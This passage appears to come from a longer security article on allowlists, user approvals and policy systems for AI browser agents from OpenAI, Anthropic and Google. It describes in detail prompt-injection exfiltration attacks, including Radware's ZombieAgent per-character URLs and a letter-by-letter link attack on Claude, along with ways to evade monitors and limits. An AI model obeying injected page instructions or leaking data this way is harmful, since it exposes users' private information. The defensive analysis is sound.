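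In March 2026, OpenAI said that this protection, which it calls Safe Url, also covers navigation and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research. OpenAI promises only to prevent agents from quietly leaking data through the URL itself. The text on a public page may still be false or contain hostile instructions, and the promise does not cover private data that an agent types into a form on that page.

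Some addresses may also skip the check against the index. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger writes that, as he understands it, ChatGPT treats any address in the user's message as safe for the rest of the chat. He also warns that OpenAI's developers may not apply the check everywhere. The check's predecessor was missing from the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS.

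### Leaks through a choice of public addresses

An agent can reveal private data without writing it into an address. If an attacker has ten public pages, one for each digit, the agent can send a phone number by opening the pages in the right order. Every address is public, but the attacker learns the number from the sequence of visits.

*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, used this method against an earlier rule in ChatGPT. The rule let ChatGPT open an address only exactly as it had received it, so it could not add data to the end. Radware sent an email that listed a ready-made address for every letter and digit. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, ChatGPT read the email and spelled out private information by opening those addresses one at a time. To keep the characters in order, Radware made separate addresses for each position, such as `a0` for an "a" in the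 first place and `a1` for an "a" in the second. Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

The exact-URL check makes this harder because the attacker's pages must be in the index before the attack. But Rehberger points out that a fairly large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. More pages let the attacker send data faster. Each visit to one of *N* pages can carry up to log₂ *N* bits, so 1,024 pages allow up to 10 bits per visit, and a ten-digit phone number (about 33 bits) would take four visits.

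Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes or preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in one session. An attacker with one page per letter would then miss the second "l" in "hello". Radware's numbered addresses would get around this because no address repeats within a word, but a ten-digit number would require 100 pages instead of ten.

Anthropic used a different rule for Claude's web-fetching tool, which let it open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, and follow links on pages it had already fetched. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited those links. Paul's site told Claude to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter, and each page offered links for the next letter. The links Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home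 city and employer to the site. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

A domain allowlist can help against these leaks because it blocks the attacker's site, however many of the site's pages are in a public index. If an agent used both an allowlist and the exact-URL check, the attacker would need an allowed site that reveals which of its pages the agent opened, or one that redirects to the attacker's pages, as Bing's tracking links did.

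## Who chooses the list and what it costs in usefulness

A shorter allowlist gives an attacker fewer sites to exploit but also restricts which sites the agent can use. How much this restriction matters depends on the task.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests using the browser to reconcile invoices and update records in accounting software. If the invoices always come from one supplier's portal, the agent needs only two sites. An administrator can list them once, and a request for any other site is probably a mistake or an attack.

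OpenAI also suggests using the agent to compare products and request quotes from businesses. For these tasks the agent has to search the web and open sites the user may never have heard of, so nobody can write the list in advance. If the list contained only five well-known shops, the agent would miss a cheaper offer at a sixth, and the user might never find out.

Even the invoice task may need more than two entries. Many sites send visitors to another company's domain to log in, and the agent can't sign in if that domain isn't on the list. If the software checks subresource requests, the list grows further. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample policy for Amazon that permits four domain entries besides `amazon.com`, including one that serves images and a wildcard for Amazon's advertising system.

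Somebody also has to maintain the list. If the supplier moves its login page to a new domain, the agent stops working until the administrator adds that domain. Websites can also block automated browsers, so some failures are unrelated to the list.

### Lists fixed by a developer or administrator

In its guide to computer-use agents, OpenAI advises developers to keep an allowlist of domains and actions and "block everything else." The agent should do as much safe work as it can and ask for confirmation just before a risky step, such as deleting data or sending a message. OpenAI treats typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, even if the agent never presses submit. This is sensible because a page's scripts can read the text as soon as the agent types it.

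Companies can set similar rules for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can also work in a browser. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an administrator can block all sites by default and allow particular origins. Employees cannot override the restriction by approving a site themselves. The administrator can also control uploads and downloads separately for each site, so an agent could be allowed to read a supplier's portal but not upload files to it.

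OpenAI applies policies from top to bottom, and an administrator can set a policy to skip all those below it. If the allowlist is in the company-wide policy at the bottom, a policy for one department could unexpectedly switch it off for that department.

Anthropic advises administrators to start with a restrictive list and expand it as they become comfortable with the agent. Employees will run into more blocked pages at first, but their complaints will show which sites are missing from the list. In Claude's built-in browser, a user can still open a blocked page by typing its address. Claude's tools don't work there, so the user has to do that part of the task by hand.

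### Categories blocked by the vendor

Most individual users have no administrator to write a list, so the vendor sets some limits for everyone. OpenAI did this with Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) says that it blocked sites that could enable harmful or illegal activities prohibited by the company's usage policies. This blocklist mainly defended against users with harmful requests, and the agent could still visit ordinary sites that might contain injected text.

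For those sites, OpenAI relied on other safeguards:

| Safeguard | How it worked | OpenAI's test result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and instructions | The model learned to resist injected instructions | 23% susceptibility in 31 scenarios, against 62% with no mitigations |
| Injection monitor | Paused the task when it detected a suspected attack | Caught 76 of 77 attacks and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens |
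| Confirmations | The model asked before actions such as purchases or sending email | Asked in 92% of cases that needed it, averaged over 20 categories |
| Refusals | The model declined high-risk tasks such as banking transactions | Declined 94% of such tasks |
| Watch mode | Paused on sites such as email if the user became inactive or left the page | None given |

The monitor's result is less reassuring than it looks, because the monitor could evidently miss a fair number of attacks until OpenAI updated it. OpenAI had raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day, after a testing session uncovered new attacks.

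OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025, according to an update to its *Introducing Operator* (2025). ChatGPT agent also had a vendor blocklist, and companies could ask OpenAI to block more domains. OpenAI has since discontinued ChatGPT agent, according to its *ChatGPT agent*, which directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser. OpenAI also scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved browser agents into ChatGPT and Codex.

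Anthropic has relaxed its block on financial sites. When it began testing its Chrome extension with 1,000 users in August 2025, it blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content, according to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. The current rules in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still block adult and pirated content, but Claude now asks for permission before it opens a financial site. An Anthropic troubleshooting page contradicts this, because it still lists banks and investment platforms as blocked by default.

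A category block requires no work from the user, but it is a poor substitute for an allowlist. Anthropic says it has probably not found every site in the blocked categories. Blocking bank sites protects the accounts there but does not protect the agent from a hostile comment on a news site.

### Sites approved by the user

The user can also approve sites as the agent needs them. This suits open-ended tasks because the list can grow with the search. By default, Codex asks before it uses each new host, and the user can allow the host for the current chat, allow it permanently or decline, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. OpenAI calls the saved hosts an "allowlist," but Codex asks the user about unlisted sites rather than blocking them.

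Asking the user to approve each new site produces too many requests. If an agent compares coffee makers at twelve new shops, the user gets twelve requests, nearly all of them harmless, and a shop's name tells the user little about what is on its pages. Requests like these can lead to the habitual approvals that Vardanyan warns about. Operator's 92% result doesn't resolve this concern, because it measures how often the model asked for confirmation, not how often users noticed a problem.

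Claude in Chrome has used several designs to reduce approval requests. In its older side panel, Claude proposes a plan that lists the sites it wants to use, and the user approves them together. Claude must ask again before using any other site. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a newer panel without this plan, where a user in manual mode can allow one action or all actions on a website. A permanent approval saves time, but it still applies when the agent returns to the site for a different task. Even with a permanent approval, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization.

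The newer panel now approves actions automatically by default. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, compares each action with the user's request, including navigating to a new website and typing on a page. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. Users can also skip all approvals, but then nothing checks Claude's actions automatically.

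ChatGPT's cloud browser still asks about every new site by default. Users can instead have ChatGPT review each address and ask only when one looks unsafe. With either setting, it is designed to ask separately before consequential actions such as confirming a booking or making a payment.

Automatic approval largely avoids asking users too many questions, but it replaces a fixed rule with a model's judgment. An attacker may be able to trick the classifier into accepting a hostile site as relevant to the task.

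### Lists derived from the task

A system can also work out a list from the user's request. Google's design for this in Chrome, which Parker described in December 2025, is called Agent Origin Sets. Suppose the user asks the agent to collect the ingredients for a recipe and put them in a shopping cart:

1. The main model proposes the origins it wants to use.
2. A separate gating function checks whether each origin is relevant to the user's task.
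3. The recipe site becomes read-only.
4. The grocery store becomes read-writable, so the agent can also fill the cart.
5. If the agent later wants another origin, the gating function has to approve it first.

A comment under the recipe might tell the agent to open the user's email. The gating function doesn't receive the comment and should reject the email site as irrelevant to grocery shopping. But it won't block a comment that tells the agent to add an expensive bottle of wine to the order, because both origins are already approved. Chrome then relies on another model to check whether each action serves the user's goal, and on the user to confirm the purchase.

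A relevant site can also be untrustworthy. If a user is searching for coffee makers, a gating function could approve a new shop set up by an attacker because it is relevant to the search. Chrome has a separate, fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones, and asks the user before the agent opens them.

The simpler first version did not track read-only origins, and Google planned to adjust it after seeing how often it interrupted real tasks. It probably left data theft across origins possible, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington still found the preconditions for it in Chrome with Gemini in early 2026.

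Meng and colleagues built a stricter system called CELLMATE. Before the agent opens any page, a language model reads the user's request and predicts which domains the task needs. The researchers tested three models on tasks that named between zero and three sites, and accuracy ranged from 93% to 100% across models and task groups. GPT-5.1 scored lowest, with 14 errors on 205 tasks that named one site. The models sometimes left out a required site, which would prevent the agent from finishing the task.

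When a request names no site, the correct prediction is an empty list. The models sometimes guessed anyway, for example by choosing `sony.com` for a task about a Sony television's product page. CELLMATE is designed to reject such requests. It would accept "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but not "purchase a coffee maker." Requiring the user to choose the shop lets it avoid the hardest part of the open-ended task.

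### Limits on actions within a site

CELLMATE's more important addition is to limit what the agent can do on an allowed site. It examines the requests the browser sends to the site's server, because a request usually has a definite meaning, while a click at a certain point on the screen could mean almost anything. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for instance, one kind of request adds an SSH key, a credential that gives its holder access to the account.

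In CELLMATE, the website's developers, or someone else the user trusts, write an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to actions. They also write policies that allow or deny these actions, sometimes with conditions such as a $50 limit on an Amazon order. A hijacked agent could get around that limit by placing two orders of $49, so CELLMATE can also count orders. A language model selects the policies the task requires, and the user confirms them before the agent starts.

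Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE's enforcement with two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. The selected policies allowed the agent to read and write issues. To simulate a fully hijacked agent, they wrote 12 scripts that directly attempted the attacker's goals, such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's SSH key. CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts.

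A domain allowlist containing only `gitlab.com` could have stopped the scripts from sending tokens directly to an outside server, but not from deleting a project or adding an SSH key. The test is therefore good evidence that limits within a site can stop attacks that a domain allowlist misses. The test also doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists injection.

However, the researchers chose attacks that required actions the policy forbade. The policy allowed comments on issues, and CELLMATE doesn't check what a comment contains. A hijacked agent could still paste private data into a comment on a public issue for the attacker to read.

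The system added between 7% and 15% to page-loading time, which would be hard to notice next to the model's response time. The main burden is writing and updating the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and many websites would have to cooperate for sitemaps to cover the web. A company could manage this for its two invoice sites, but a shopper can't expect every small shop to provide a sitemap.

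### Attack success rates for Claude in Chrome

Anthropic has published several attack success rates for its browser agent. The newest are in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which announced the extension's 2026 release on all paid plans.

| Date | Model or product | Test | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
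| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Combinations of known effective techniques | Not given | Under 0.08% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7%, with November 2025 safeguards |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Same stronger attacks | Not given | 0.3% |

Willison called the 11.2% rate "still a catastrophic failure rate," and it was clearly too high for an agent with access to someone's email. The later rates are far lower, but Anthropic changed the test, so the table doesn't show a steady fall from 23.6% to zero. It retired an earlier evaluation after Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted every attack in it without added safeguards. The rates also depend heavily on test conditions. Opus 4.8's was under 0.08% in the table's test with safeguards, but 31.5% in the Opus 5 system card's test without them.

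The results for Opus 4.5 are a fairer comparison because they come from the same set of attacks. The November 2025 safeguards were probes that scan web content for injected instructions, and they lowered the rate by less than one percentage point. The zero rate for Opus 5 is the combined result of a more resistant model, better probes and the classifier that checks actions.

None of these figures measures what site permissions contribute. In August 2025, Anthropic ran all its tests in autonomous mode, in which Claude acts without asking for most approvals. The improvement to 11.2% came from several combined changes, including new instructions and blocked site categories. The newest rates count only attacks that reached the model. If an allowlist kept the agent from opening a hostile page, that attack would be left out of the rate rather than counted as a successful defense.

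To measure the tradeoff between security and usefulness directly, researchers would have to run the same tasks and attacks with and without an allowlist, then count the completed tasks and successful attacks. The Silent Egress experiment tested an allowlist by itself, but its agent only had to summarize one page, so the list had little chance of blocking anything the task needed. Meng and colleagues considered a broad test of both security and usefulness infeasible with existing benchmarks. The benchmark they used, WASP, covers only two websites, and its fixed attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time even against OpenAI's older o1 model.

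### Whether better models make strict lists less necessary

The benefit of an allowlist depends on how many attacks the agent encounters, how many would succeed, how many of those need a site off the list, and how much harm they would do. If a better model reduces the attack success rate from 10% to 0.1% and nothing else changes, the benefit falls by a factor of 100, but the allowlist still blocks just as many useful pages.

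For shopping and research, this is a good reason to relax the list. A strict list would make these tasks much less useful in order to prevent attacks that now rarely succeed. For the invoice task, the list still makes sense because it needs only an occasional update, which is worth doing to prevent even a very small chance of sending a company's financial records to a stranger.

Anthropic cites its improved defenses as the reason it can let Claude act without approval for every step, so a person may be less likely to stop an attack that gets past them. Attackers also change their methods, and Anthropic still warns in its safety advice that new attacks could succeed. It recommends a restrictive allowlist for organizations that handle sensitive data.

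An allowlist does little about the agent's own mistakes. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, it found 13 errors, five of them serious or hard to reverse. In one, the agent emailed the wrong person, and in another it set a medication reminder for the wrong date. These errors happened on sites the agent needed for the task, so an allowlist would not have prevented them.

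For open-ended tasks, limiting the agent's access to private data is often easier than limiting its access to websites. Like Borah, Anthropic recommends a browser profile without sensitive accounts. ChatGPT's cloud browser doesn't use the logins, cookies or saved passwords in the user's own browser, although it keeps any sessions the user starts in the cloud browser. An agent can then compare coffee makers at unfamiliar shops while exposing little private data for an attacker to steal, and the user can log in to the chosen shop to pay.
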